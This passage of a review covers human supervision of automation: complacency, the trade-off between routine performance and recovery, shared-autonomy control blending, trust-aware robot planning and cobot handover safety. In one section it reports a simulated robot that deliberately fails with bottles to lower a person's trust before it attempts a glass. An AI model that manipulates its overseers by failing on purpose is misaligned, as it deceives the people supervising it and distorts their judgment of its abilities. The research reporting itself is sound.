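Experiments also suggest that people often miss an automated system's first failure and detect later ones better. In a laboratory, the second failure may come ten minutes after the first, when people still remember it. If a machine fails once a year, almost every failure is effectively a first one for its supervisor, who has by then forgotten the last failure or moved to another job. Most experiments include several failures in one session, so they probably underestimate how badly people monitor very reliable equipment.

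Laboratory experiments also make monitoring harder in one respect. The automation usually fails at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. Pilots and plant operators can learn when failures are more likely, such as in icing conditions or just after maintenance, and may check more often at those times. A supervisor who knows this could check a machine rarely and still catch most of its failures, as long as it failed in ways they had learned to expect.

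### The trade-off between routine work and recovery

Besides becoming more reliable, automation can take over more of the job, which affects how well people recover when it fails. Some researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. A system has a higher degree of automation (DOA) if it takes over later stages of a task or more of any one stage. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the evidence they had gathered in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies.

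In medical equipment, the stages are drawing attention to an abnormal symptom, combining several symptoms into a diagnosis, recommending a treatment and delivering the drug through a pump. For each study, the meta-analysis ranked the systems from least to most automated and ranked people's performance with them. It then calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if every step up in automation came with better performance and −1 if every step up came with worse performance.

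| Measure | Number of studies | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally went with better routine work and worse recovery from failures. The trade-off looked much steeper in six studies that compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects an action. In those studies, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. A plausible reason is that people who choose each action themselves have to keep track of the situation. Cars at Levels 2 and 3 are well past the point where automation starts selecting actions, and so is an AI agent that edits files without asking.

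The evidence for the figure of −0.90 is weaker than it looks. Only two of the six studies supplied data on performance after a failure, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. The team also found the pattern after the fact, by searching the data for something that might explain the differences between studies. Two experiments from one group cannot establish that selecting actions is the critical step, but the idea is worth testing properly.

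The broader trade-off has better support, but because the analysis used ranks, it shows only the direction of the trade-off and not whether a failure delayed people by two seconds or two minutes. The analysts also counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. People reported a lower workload under higher automation in six studies, a higher one in two and no difference in four. Most participants were students, and only three studies used experts.

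No degree of automation was clearly best. In the pooled data, each increase in automation seems to improve routine performance somewhat but reduce people's ability to recover. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had raised hopes that a medium degree would keep people in the loop with little downside. A designer who cares most about recovery would leave people at least part of the work of choosing and carrying out actions, and would accept slower or less accurate routine work.

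### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) addressed the shortage of experts in earlier studies by testing licensed nuclear operating crews. In a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room, the crews carried out realistic test procedures on the pressure relief system. They worked by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. More automation did not reduce their workload or worsen their handling of a failure, and their situation awareness went up.

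Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the trade-off is of little use to designers of complex systems. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that designers therefore cannot deduce how people will perform in a control room from how students perform in a simple simulation.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested the trade-off properly. A valve in the pressure relief system had failed, while the procedure system that was expected to make crews complacent kept working. An aid that works might well help people find a broken valve, so better performance with more of it would be unsurprising. But in practice, automation often fails because of faults in other equipment. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 in 2009, the automatic throttle cut engine power during the approach because a faulty altimeter gave it a false reading. For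 the crew, this was as much a failure of the automation as a fault in the throttle itself would have been. The objection is therefore convincing only if the procedure system was helping the nuclear crews find the fault and did not continue as if the valve were working.

The improvement in situation awareness is the only finding that directly contradicts the trade-off, and it is based on an unusual measure. After each scenario, the crews rated how important various plant parameters were. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that the state of a valve is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Crews may also have worked out by the end of a scenario what they had failed to understand in the middle of it. The ratings probably measure knowledge of the plant better than awareness at the moment of failure.

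The lack of any effect on failure performance is also hard to interpret because there were only eight crews. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. The study could easily have missed a smaller effect that would still matter in a nuclear plant. Each crew also faced a stuck-open valve in all four scenarios, so after the first it would have been watching for another. The crews had no competing task, and without one the 1993 participants showed no complacency either.

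The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown both sides of the trade-off. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance had not suffered, while Wickens and colleagues thought the reports deserved more. Experienced operators may sense a risk that four short scenarios do not reveal, or they may just dislike handing over work they are good at.

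Wickens and colleagues cite aviation accident reports as a sign that the problem extends beyond the laboratory. The reports show that experienced crews can lose track of what an automated aircraft is doing, but not how often this happens, because investigators rarely write up flights on which the crew took over smoothly. Wickens and colleagues say it is an open question whether the trade-off applies to complex work. The nuclear study does not refute the trade-off for students doing simple tasks, nor does it settle whether, or how strongly, it affects trained crews.

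### Experts, practice and instructions

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners show complacency, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups, in individuals and in teams, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

These conclusions are compatible with expertise and some kinds of training being useful. An expert who checks a machine as rarely as a student does may still recover faster once the failure is obvious. Practising with a machine that works mainly teaches people that it works, but Manzey and others had already found that experiencing failures during training affects how people later use an automated aid. Telling people to stay alert, however, does not remove the other tasks that compete for their attention.

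Johnson (2025), writing about human-centred industry, treats the trade-off between routine performance and recovery as clearly established, but the dispute over the nuclear crews leaves it less certain. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some studies of partly automated cars found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, while others did not. Neither paper gives a reason to revise the 2010 conclusions about experts and training.

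Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, extend the older argument to AI systems that are only supposed to advise. They argue that designers often automate a person's decision process without intending to. If a program does the analysis and presents a finished recommendation, the person who approves it may become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. The reasoning behind the degree-of-automation research implies that a doctor who reads an AI system's diagnosis before forming their own would be less able to notice an error than one who examined the patient first, even though both formally make the decision.

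## How control is divided in shared autonomy

In degree-of-automation experiments, the division of work between person and machine usually stays fixed while the person works. In shared autonomy it can change from moment to moment, because the software keeps recalculating how much of the arm's motion should come from the person. The system usually doesn't signal these changes, so the person has to infer them from how the arm moves.

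### Blending two commands

Throughout a movement, the software updates its guess at the person's goal and its own plan for getting there. For combining that plan with the person's command, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe a scheme that comes down to one line:

u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot

Here u_human is the motion the person commands, u_robot is the motion the software has planned, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the person steers alone, and at α = 1 their command has no effect on the arm. Many older kinds of assistance fit the same formula. For example, if a robot takes over once its gripper is close to an object, α jumps from 0 to 1 at that point.

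Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user. The software computes this confidence as a number, which can be high even when its prediction is wrong. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, an earlier two-page report, they used the formula c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance from the person's arm position to the predicted object and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. The formula measures only nearness, so an object the person passes on the way to another also gets a high score.

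### The wrong cup

Suppose a person wants the farther of two cups on a table. The near cup is slightly to the left of their path and the far cup is to the right. The software assumes the person wants whichever cup is closer to the robot's hand. It sets D to 40 centimetres and uses the confidence directly as α. The hand moves forward at 10 centimetres a second.

When the hand is 40 centimetres from the near cup, α is 0. Two seconds later the distance is 20 centimetres and α is 0.5. The person hasn't noticed the change, because both cups are ahead and the hand is moving forward. At 15 centimetres, when α is 0.625, they push the joystick fully to the right. If the person commands 10 centimetres a second to the right and the software plans 10 to the left, the hand's rightward speed is 10 × (1 − 2α), so it drifts left at 2.5 centimetres a second. The drift brings the hand closer to the near cup,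 which raises α and makes the drift faster.

If the person had steered right at 30 centimetres, when α was 0.25, the hand would have moved right at 5 centimetres a second. So the result depends on whether the person steers right before or after the 20-centimetre point, which is not marked.

Control passed to the robot arm without any announcement while the person and the arm seemed to agree, and the person found out only when they tried to do something different. A Level 3 car would issue a takeover request before it needed the driver to resume control, but the arm keeps moving smoothly. By the time the person notices the problem, much of the time for an easy correction has passed.

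A cap on α prevents this. If α never exceeds 0.4, a person pushing fully right can always move the hand right, though at only 2 centimetres a second close to the near cup. But the cap also limits the help when the software has picked the correct cup.

In *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013) measured this trade-off. Eight students controlled a robot called HERB by moving their arms in front of a tracking system. They had to make it grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half the trials, the researchers told the software the correct goal. In the other half, it predicted the nearer object until the student's arm was closer to the correct one. A "timid" mode capped the software's share of control (α), while an "aggressive" mode took control as soon as the software's confidence in its prediction passed a threshold.

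The average task took about 28 seconds. A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds, and the aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer than the timid one overall. But the robot was wrong half the time, which would be unacceptable in a real product. Dragan and colleagues estimated that aggressive help would be faster on average if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. At that rate, a wrong takeover adds about five times as much time as a correct one saves (0.84 divided by 0.16).

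The 16% figure comes from eight students and one robot, which is too little evidence to design by. The researchers also deliberately made the robot's errors about as hard to override as they could while still letting a person correct them. The imbalance is probably more general, because a correct takeover saves a little steering, while a person has to notice a wrong one, fight it and then undo the movement. HERB's users even had an advantage over the person with the joystick, because the software predicted the goal from the user's own arm. They could change the prediction by reaching towards the right object, whatever the robot's arm was doing.

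### Helping before the goal is certain

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when some important fact is hidden, in this case the person's goal. The software keeps a probability for every possible goal and updates these probabilities with each command, so it doesn't have to commit to one goal.

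Each cup starts with a 50% chance of being the one the person wants. Pushing forward is equally likely whichever cup the person wants, so it doesn't change these odds. Suppose that at any moment a person who wants the far cup has a 60% chance of pushing right, and a person who wants the near cup has a 20% chance. One push to the right makes the far cup three times as likely as the near one, which raises its probability to 75%. A second push to the right raises it to 90%.

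The software then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting the cost for each goal by the probability of that goal:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a, u)

In this formula, b(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g is the cost of taking action a in position x, given the user's command u, and then continuing to g optimally. Suppose the cost is the time left to reach a cup. Moving forward leaves 4 seconds to either cup, while moving left leaves 3 seconds to the near cup and 7 to the far one. If each cup is 50% likely, the expected time is 4 seconds for moving forward and 5 for moving left, so the robot moves forward. This helps the user even though the robot can't tell which cup is right, whereas blending that depends on confidence in a single goal would give no help. The robot moves left only once the near cup is more than 75% likely.

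Javdani and colleagues count only the person's commands as evidence about the goal. If the software also counted the arm's motion, then moving the arm towards the near cup would make that cup seem a more likely goal, much as the drift in the blending example raised α. To keep the calculation manageable, the software plans as if it were about to learn the true goal, so it never moves the arm just to test the person. Users would probably find such movements annoying.

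The method can still choose the wrong cup, for example if a tremor or a detour around a bottle makes the commands misleading. It also considers only the goals on its list. Jonnavittula and Mehta (2024) note that many shared autonomy methods need such a list in advance. If the person wants a spoon that isn't on it, any help the robot gives will hinder them. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, address this with a robot that detects when none of its known goals explains the person's commands. The robot then gives back control, watches the person do the task and adds the new goal to its list.

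The assumption that people steer as if they were getting no help is also weak. Aronson and Short (2024) had participants steer a ball on a computer screen to pop bubbles, and found that the participants noticed changes in the assistance and worked out how to adapt to it. Someone who has learned that a robot arm pulls left may aim to the right of the cup they want, and the software could take this as evidence that they want a different cup, further to the right.

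People can also adapt in ways that help the software. Dragan and colleagues trained users to exaggerate their movements so that the goal was easier to predict, and scored the predictions from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right). The average score rose from 0.19 to 0.27 for four users controlling an arm that moves very differently from a person's, and from 0.21 to 0.42 for four others controlling a simulated robot with human-like joints. The researchers thought only the larger gain was big enough to noticeably improve the assistance, so the training is of limited use with the less human-like arm.

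### When people prefer the slower method

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with ordinary blending in a study in which people steered a robot arm to grasp objects. Users finished significantly faster and gave fewer commands with the new method, but they tended to prefer blending and explained that they were giving up speed for more control. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that people preferred whatever got the task done fastest.

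The eight HERB users mostly preferred the faster mode, but on easy tasks where the robot had the right goal, half of them chose the timid mode. Some chose it even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

Wanting control can be a sensible precaution. According to Dragan and Srinivasa's two-page report, users who had seen the robot go wrong stopped trusting the aggressive mode, and they could not tell from its motion whether it was right this time. If a person can't recognise a wrong takeover early, and it sets them back five times as much as a correct one helps, keeping control is worth a few extra seconds. Task completion time doesn't reflect this benefit unless the study includes enough errors.

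The people who most need these arms may have different preferences from students. Jonnavittula and Mehta report that disabled adults who operate assistive robots preferred shared autonomy to both full autonomy and full manual control. A designer can infer from this that both extremes should be avoided, but not which α to choose. In Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project, users make that choice. In an exploratory study, people with and without spinal cord injuries described in words how they wanted the system to share control, and the researchers changed the arbitration to match.

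### Losing track of who is steering

Mode confusion occurs when a person acts as if a machine were in one mode while it is in another. In 1992 an Air Inter Airbus hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One likely explanation is that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which the same digits set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, about four times the intended rate.

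To control all the joints of an assistive arm, the user has to switch the joystick between modes. A push to the left might slide the hand in one mode and rotate it in another. Remembering the current mode takes effort, and some users find it difficult or impossible even to press the button that changes it. Automatic assistance can reduce how often users have to switch modes.

But blending adds a mode that has no button or label, which is whether the person or the software is mostly in charge. Dragan and colleagues saw some users in the aggressive mode move their arms along with the robot's without realising that they were not controlling it. This did no harm because the robot was doing what they wanted. If it had then turned towards the wrong object, these users would have had to notice that they weren't steering before they could correct it. Someone can therefore be out of the loop while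 their hands are busy, which weakens the idea that a person with a joystick gets practice from every reach.

Haptic shared control tries to solve this through touch. The person and a motor both push on the same joystick or steering wheel, and its position determines the motion. In ordinary blending, the joystick feels the same whether α is 0.1 or 0.9. The person reaching for the far cup under haptic control would instead feel a tug towards the near one as soon as the assistance began, two seconds before the tipping point in the example. They could then push back, or relax and let the software continue.

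This works only if the person is strong enough to resist the force, which is a serious limitation for someone with weak or paralysed hands. People may also come to rely on the force. In 2015, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter tested steering-wheel guidance on 32 drivers in a simulator. Continuous guidance kept cars closer to the middle of the lane than guidance that acted only when the car had strayed. But when the researchers switched the guidance off without warning, drivers who had been receiving it continuously steered worse for a short time, while the others did not. The person can also feel which way the software is pulling, but not how good its prediction is, which a confidence display is meant to show.

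### Planning with a model of trust

A robot can also account for the person's likely reaction. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot programmed to guide its user towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against the user's preference, while trying to keep their trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) models trust as the hidden variable in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

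Their robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The person and robot score points as a team, as follows. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Letting the robot try pays if its chance of success is above |
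|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

The robot's plan represents trust as a number from 1 to 7. Using data from 222 people online, Chen and colleagues estimated how trust changes after each success, failure or intervention, and how trust affects what people do next. In the model, trust determines *b*, the chance of success that the person expects. The person then leaves the robot alone with probability S(*b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With the glass, a person who expects a 50% chance of success leaves the robot alone about 5% of the time, and one who expects a 90% chance does so about 86% of the time.

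The robot cannot observe trust directly, so it estimates trust from the person's interventions and its own results. It can then choose actions partly for their effect on trust. Chen and colleagues found that their model fitted people's choices only slightly better than a model that left out trust. Their model also had more parameters, which tends to improve the fit anyway.

One experiment had 201 people watch videos online, and another had 20 people work with a real robot. The comparison robot did not account for trust and started with the glass, which was worth the most points. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Online, people intervened 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can with the trust-aware robot than with the comparison robot. With the real robot, the reductions were 71% and 100%. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored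 significantly higher in both experiments.

The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention was a mistake, and any method that discouraged people from intervening would have raised the score. Picking up plastic bottles is also poor evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass, so the same sequence could produce overtrust in a robot that was good with bottles but bad with glasses.

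Chen and colleagues examined that possibility in simulation, with a robot that failed 90% of the time when it tried to lift the glass. Letting it try would lose 7.8 points on average, so the person ought to step in. The researchers also allowed the robot to fail on purpose. In the plan that maximised the score, the robot first reached for the can to test whether the person would intervene. If they didn't, it deliberately failed with the bottles to lower their trust before it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust.

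The most trusted robot did worse because trust is useful only when it stops people from intervening unnecessarily. A trusting person stands by while the robot breaks the glass. The difference of 0.29 points is small, though, and it comes from simulated people who behaved exactly as the model predicted. Real people might realize that the robot was failing on purpose, and they would then learn little about its ability from a dropped bottle. Chen and colleagues assumed that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, and their robot arm could not tell the person that it was bad with glasses. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies a similar model to a robot moving through a workspace, where trust depends on how the robot handled earlier incidents and affects whether the person takes over.

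### Stepping in too early or too late

Whether an intervention helps depends on when the person steps in and what they do next, and experience may affect both. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced) supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and measured how much ground the robot covered.

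Novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, usually when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. More experienced operators gave it time to free itself and tended to direct it away from the trouble, whereas in one tunnel novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage. The robot covered more ground after interventions by intermediate and experienced operators than after those by novices, which made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone.

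Novices were about as confident as experienced operators. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. Letting the most confident people intervene would therefore not have selected the best ones.

In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious difficulty until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Few participants noticed and corrected this mistake, which is harder to spot than a robot stuck against a wall because the robot keeps driving smoothly. Others had presumably already used their one intervention on a harmless delay that the robot could have managed itself, so they couldn't correct the later mistake.

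The differences between groups are less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Jiang and colleagues analysed the 108 runs as if each came from a different person, but every participant contributed four. This makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The experienced group also had only five members. The limit of one intervention gave people a reason to wait that they might not have in a real mission.

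Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. All but two said they would help if asked, and the other two had no preference. A request would solve the timing problem if the robot can detect that it is stuck. In the third tunnel, a request would not have helped unless the robot could also recognise that it had made a poor choice.

*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) describes software that chooses which operator should respond when a robot asks for help with a failure, based on the operators' abilities, past speed and current workload. In a simulation with one operator beside the robot and one working remotely, the share of failures fixed in time rose from 78% under random assignment to 95% with the software. The remote operator's success rate rose from 55% to 82%, while the local operator succeeded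 every time under either method. These figures imply that the software sent roughly 70% of the failures to the local operator, who was faster. In a hospital, the local operator might be a nurse, whose other work would be interrupted by each request.

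## How cobots hand over objects, and what workplace injuries show

When one person hands an object to another, the transfer takes about 500 milliseconds on average, according to *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023). To match that, a robot handing over a wrench has to decide in a fraction of a second when to let go. The worker closes a hand on the wrench and relies on the gripper to open at the right moment.

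### From signal to release

*Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) divides a handover into the phases before and after the receiver touches the object. Before contact, the partners have to agree, often without speaking, on what is being handed over, when and where. The giver extends an arm, tilts the object towards the receiver and signals with their gaze. The receiver usually starts reaching while the giver's arm is still moving, and their hands meet roughly halfway. A good giver also considers the receiver's next task, for example by holding a screwdriver by the shaft so that the receiver can take the handle.

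Handovers improve when robots copy these habits. In the experiments that Ortenzi and colleagues reviewed, people reached for the object sooner when the robot signalled with its gaze. They also finished their next task faster when the robot presented the object so that they didn't have to adjust their grip.

Once the receiver touches the object, both partners hold it. Each hand carries part of the weight (the load force) and squeezes the object to stop it slipping (the grip force). If two opposing fingers each press with force *G*, and the coefficient of friction is *μ*, friction can support a load of at most *2μG*. With a coefficient of 0.5, each newton of grip from each finger supports up to one newton of weight.

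Suppose a robot passes a worker a half-kilogram wrench, which weighs about 5 newtons. If the gripper opens when the worker's grip has reached only 2 newtons, the wrench slips through their fingers. If the gripper stays shut after the worker has a firm hold, the worker pulls harder. A gripper squeezing with 20 newtons can resist a pull of about 20 newtons, and when it opens, the worker's hand jerks back, which is annoying and, if the object is a knife, dangerous.

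Human givers avoid both errors by loosening their grip roughly in proportion as their share of the load falls, while still gripping slightly harder than that load requires. Ortenzi and colleagues conclude that the giver is responsible for the object's safety and the receiver for the timing of the transfer.

Givers also use vision to time their release. In *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object* (Controzzi, Singh and colleagues, 2018), 14 people repeatedly held out a 160-gram object fitted with force sensors. An experimenter reached for it at one of three speeds, chosen at random. When the givers could see, they began to let go just as the experimenter's hand made contact, whatever its speed, and they let go faster if the hand had approached faster. Blindfolded givers began to let go later, and the delay depended on the speed of the reach.

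A robot that relies on a weight sensor is in a similar position to the blindfolded givers. *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (2023) reports that the receiver's grip becomes stronger than the giver's before either person feels the load shift. By the time the robot detects a change in weight, a human giver would already have started letting go.

In a second experiment, Controzzi and colleagues had 11 men take an object from a robotic hand that varied when it began to release and how long the release took. The men found handovers more fluent when the hand reacted and released sooner, and they rarely thought a handover too fast. But in an earlier study cited in the paper, people did not find handovers safe or coordinated if the robot finished letting go as soon as they were supporting the object's full weight. So people seem to like a prompt release, but to want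 the robot to hold on until they have more than minimal control of the object.

### How a robot decides to let go

Many robots release an object once the person's pull reaches a fixed force. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025), the gripper opened when the person pulled with at least 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object. If the person did not pull hard enough within 10 seconds of the robot's request to take the object, the gripper opened anyway. This time limit keeps the robot from holding on indefinitely, but it means the gripper can open when no one is holding the object.

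*Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) compared its own method with two threshold rules. Under the first rule, the robot let go when it detected more than 1 newton of force in any direction. Under the second, it let go when the person was carrying at least 80% of the object's weight, with a minimum of 0.5 newtons for light objects.

Under the weight rule, a robot can fail to release an object or release it too early. For a one-kilogram bottle, the person has to lift with almost 8 newtons before the robot lets go, so someone who holds the bottle firmly without lifting may never get it. For a 20-gram toothbrush, 0.5 newtons is enough, and a finger lightly touching it from below can produce that.

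Li and colleagues' robot instead moves the object slightly up and down and measures how the hand responds. An accidental touch from below resists only the downward movement, while a firm grasp resists both. The robot lets go when its measurements show with 99% confidence that the person can support half the weight and push back with 0.5 newtons in either direction.

Twelve blindfolded people each took 10 objects from the robot under each rule. Three judges watched videos without knowing which rule the robot was using, and decided whether the person had a firm grasp when the robot let go.

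| Release method | Successful handovers | Workload, 0–100 (lower is better) | Usability, 0–100 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any force above 1 newton | 81 of 120 | 28.9 | 67.9 |
| Person carries most of the weight | 78 of 120 | 39.3 | 56.5 |
| Probing movements | 117 of 120 | 34.6 | 63.5 |

The blindfolds isolated the effect of the robot's decision, but they also exaggerated the practical difference between the methods, because a person who can see the gripper opening can often tighten their grip in time. The comparison therefore applies best to someone who can't see the gripper, such as a mechanic reaching out from under a car.

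The 1-newton rule failed in almost a third of handovers and the probing method in 3 of 120, yet participants rated the 1-newton rule slightly easier to use. Li and colleagues regard the scores as comparable, and with 12 participants the difference may be chance. One participant complained that the probing robot sometimes took too long to check. Dropping a bottle in a laboratory has no consequences for the participant, while waiting is tedious every time, so ratings like these are a poor guide to which robot a worker could safely rely on.

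### Keeping pace with the person

A robot also has to decide when to offer the next object. Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu (2015), in *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers*, began by filming eight pairs of people unloading a dish rack. When the receiver had an extra puzzle to solve, the giver slowed down and often paused. Givers paused 79 times, but they held the dish out while waiting in only three of those pauses. More often, they kept it close to their body until the receiver was ready.

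The researchers then programmed a robot arm to pass plates and cups in three ways. The proactive robot fetched the next item and held it out immediately, whatever the person was doing. The reactive robot didn't start fetching until the person had finished. The adaptive robot slowed down or paused if the person took more than 1.36 seconds to put an item away, the average time for people without a puzzle.

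Twenty-four people each worked with all three robots. When they only had to put the dishes on a shelf, the robots did about equally well, because the people were faster than the arm. When they also had to solve an arithmetic problem for each item, teams finished fastest with the proactive robot, followed by the adaptive robot and then the reactive one.

Participants rated the proactive robot the least fluent partner, although its teams spent the least time idle. They rated the adaptive and reactive robots about equally. One participant described still working on a problem while "feeling like I have to pick up the next plate".

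The proactive robot may not be the best choice for a factory. Huang and colleagues did not measure arithmetic mistakes, so the teams may have gained some of their speed by rushing. The participants were also mostly very young adults who spent only a few minutes with each robot. Workers might get used to the pressure over months, or it might wear them down.

### Robots that learn when to help

Huang's robot followed hand-written rules about when to wait. Researchers now also control robots with vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models have to learn both how to move and when to help from recordings of a person operating the robot by remote control.

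Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Assist* that these models can start a handover before the person is ready because of how they plan. Their model uses images of the scene to predict the robot's next 16 movements, which covered 1.6 seconds of the recordings. Suppose a recording shows a worker tightening a bolt and then holding out a hand for a screwdriver. Half a second before the hand comes out, the image shows the worker still busy with the bolt, but the 1.6 seconds of movement paired with that image include the start of the robot's reach. The model therefore learns to sometimes start reaching while the worker is still busy.

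To measure this, the researchers left the robot holding an object in front of a person who sat still for five minutes. The robot made an average of 2.8 unwanted handovers when it carried out all 16 movements before looking again, and 0.1 when it carried out only four. Looking more often made its motion jerkier, so the team also developed a correction that favors movements close to the robot's usual waiting positions. With the correction, the robot made no unwanted handovers even when it carried out all 16 movements.

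Sixteen people then assembled a radio with two versions of the robot. One looked again after every four movements, and the other after every 12, with the correction switched on. The 12-movement version finished faster and needed fewer resets, and 11 of the 16 people preferred it. But it bumped people's hands eight times during handovers, compared with once for the four-movement version.

Xu and colleagues blame slower reactions, because seven of the eight collisions happened where the correction was inactive. At the speed they used, 12 movements take about 0.8 seconds, in which a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 40 centimetres. Nobody was hurt, and nobody said the bumps made them uncomfortable. People may reasonably accept a few light knocks from a faster robot. Still, their preference shows that measuring workers' comfort with a robot can't replace counting its collisions.

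Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *HABIT* that robots behave badly around people partly because most training recordings contain no people. They recorded 164 hours of robots working with people on 60 tasks. In one, a person lifts objects off a shelf so the robot can dust underneath. In joint tasks like this, the typical coordination failure was the robot starting its next step before the person had finished theirs. When the two worked on separate jobs at the same table, the typical failure was a collision.

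The robot's behavior depended heavily on the details of the recordings. In an early version, operators paused the robot when someone's arm approached, and the trained robot often collided with people. When operators pulled the robot back instead, it learned to retreat. If the person in the recordings always pointed at an object right after the instruction, the robot learned to act without waiting for the gesture. After the researchers varied the delay, it would wait for up to four minutes.

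One model trained on the final recordings made the robot retreat in all 92 cases in which a person's arm entered its workspace. A second model did so in about 102 of 110. The first result is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, a worker who reaches past a robot 500 times a shift could be hit about 15 times. The person in these trials also followed a script, and real co-workers are less predictable.

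### Safeguards that do not depend on good timing

Factories protect workers with safeguards that work independently of how the robot decides when to help. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, set out the main ones for cobots.

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between person and robot, and the robot slows or stops before they can touch. The minimum distance is roughly

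*S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + margin*

where *v_h* is the person's speed, *v_r* is the robot's speed, *T_r* is the time the system takes to react, *T_s* is the time the robot takes to stop, and *B* is the distance it travels while braking. The margin allows for sensor errors and for a hand reaching past the sensor's boundary. The specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second if the system does not measure it. For a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds, the distance is 0.89 metres plus the margin.

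Under speed and separation monitoring, an arm moving towards an outstretched hand breaches the minimum separation distance long before it reaches the hand, so the robot has to stop and let the worker reach for the object.

Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or hit. The limits vary by body part and draw on research into when pressure begins to hurt. For a hand, the specification allows up to 140 newtons if the robot traps it against something and 280 newtons for a brief bump. It also limits pressure, because a force that is harmless from a padded arm can cause a deep cut from a blade.

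The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, includes the requirements for these safeguards. It also uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot". In practice, this means the company that installs the robot has to assess the whole job, including the gripper, the part and the surroundings. An arm sold as a cobot may still need a fence if it handles sheet metal with sharp edges.

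The older name could encourage overtrust if workers assume that anything called a cobot is safe to touch. The label on the evacuation robot may have had a similar effect. Nobody has shown that the name causes accidents, but the risk is a good reason to assess the safety of the application rather than the arm.

Both safeguards still work if the worker's attention lapses, a major advantage over asking people to stay alert. But they cover only some handover failures, and a robot that stays within every force limit can still drop a heavy tool on someone's foot.

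### What the injury records contain

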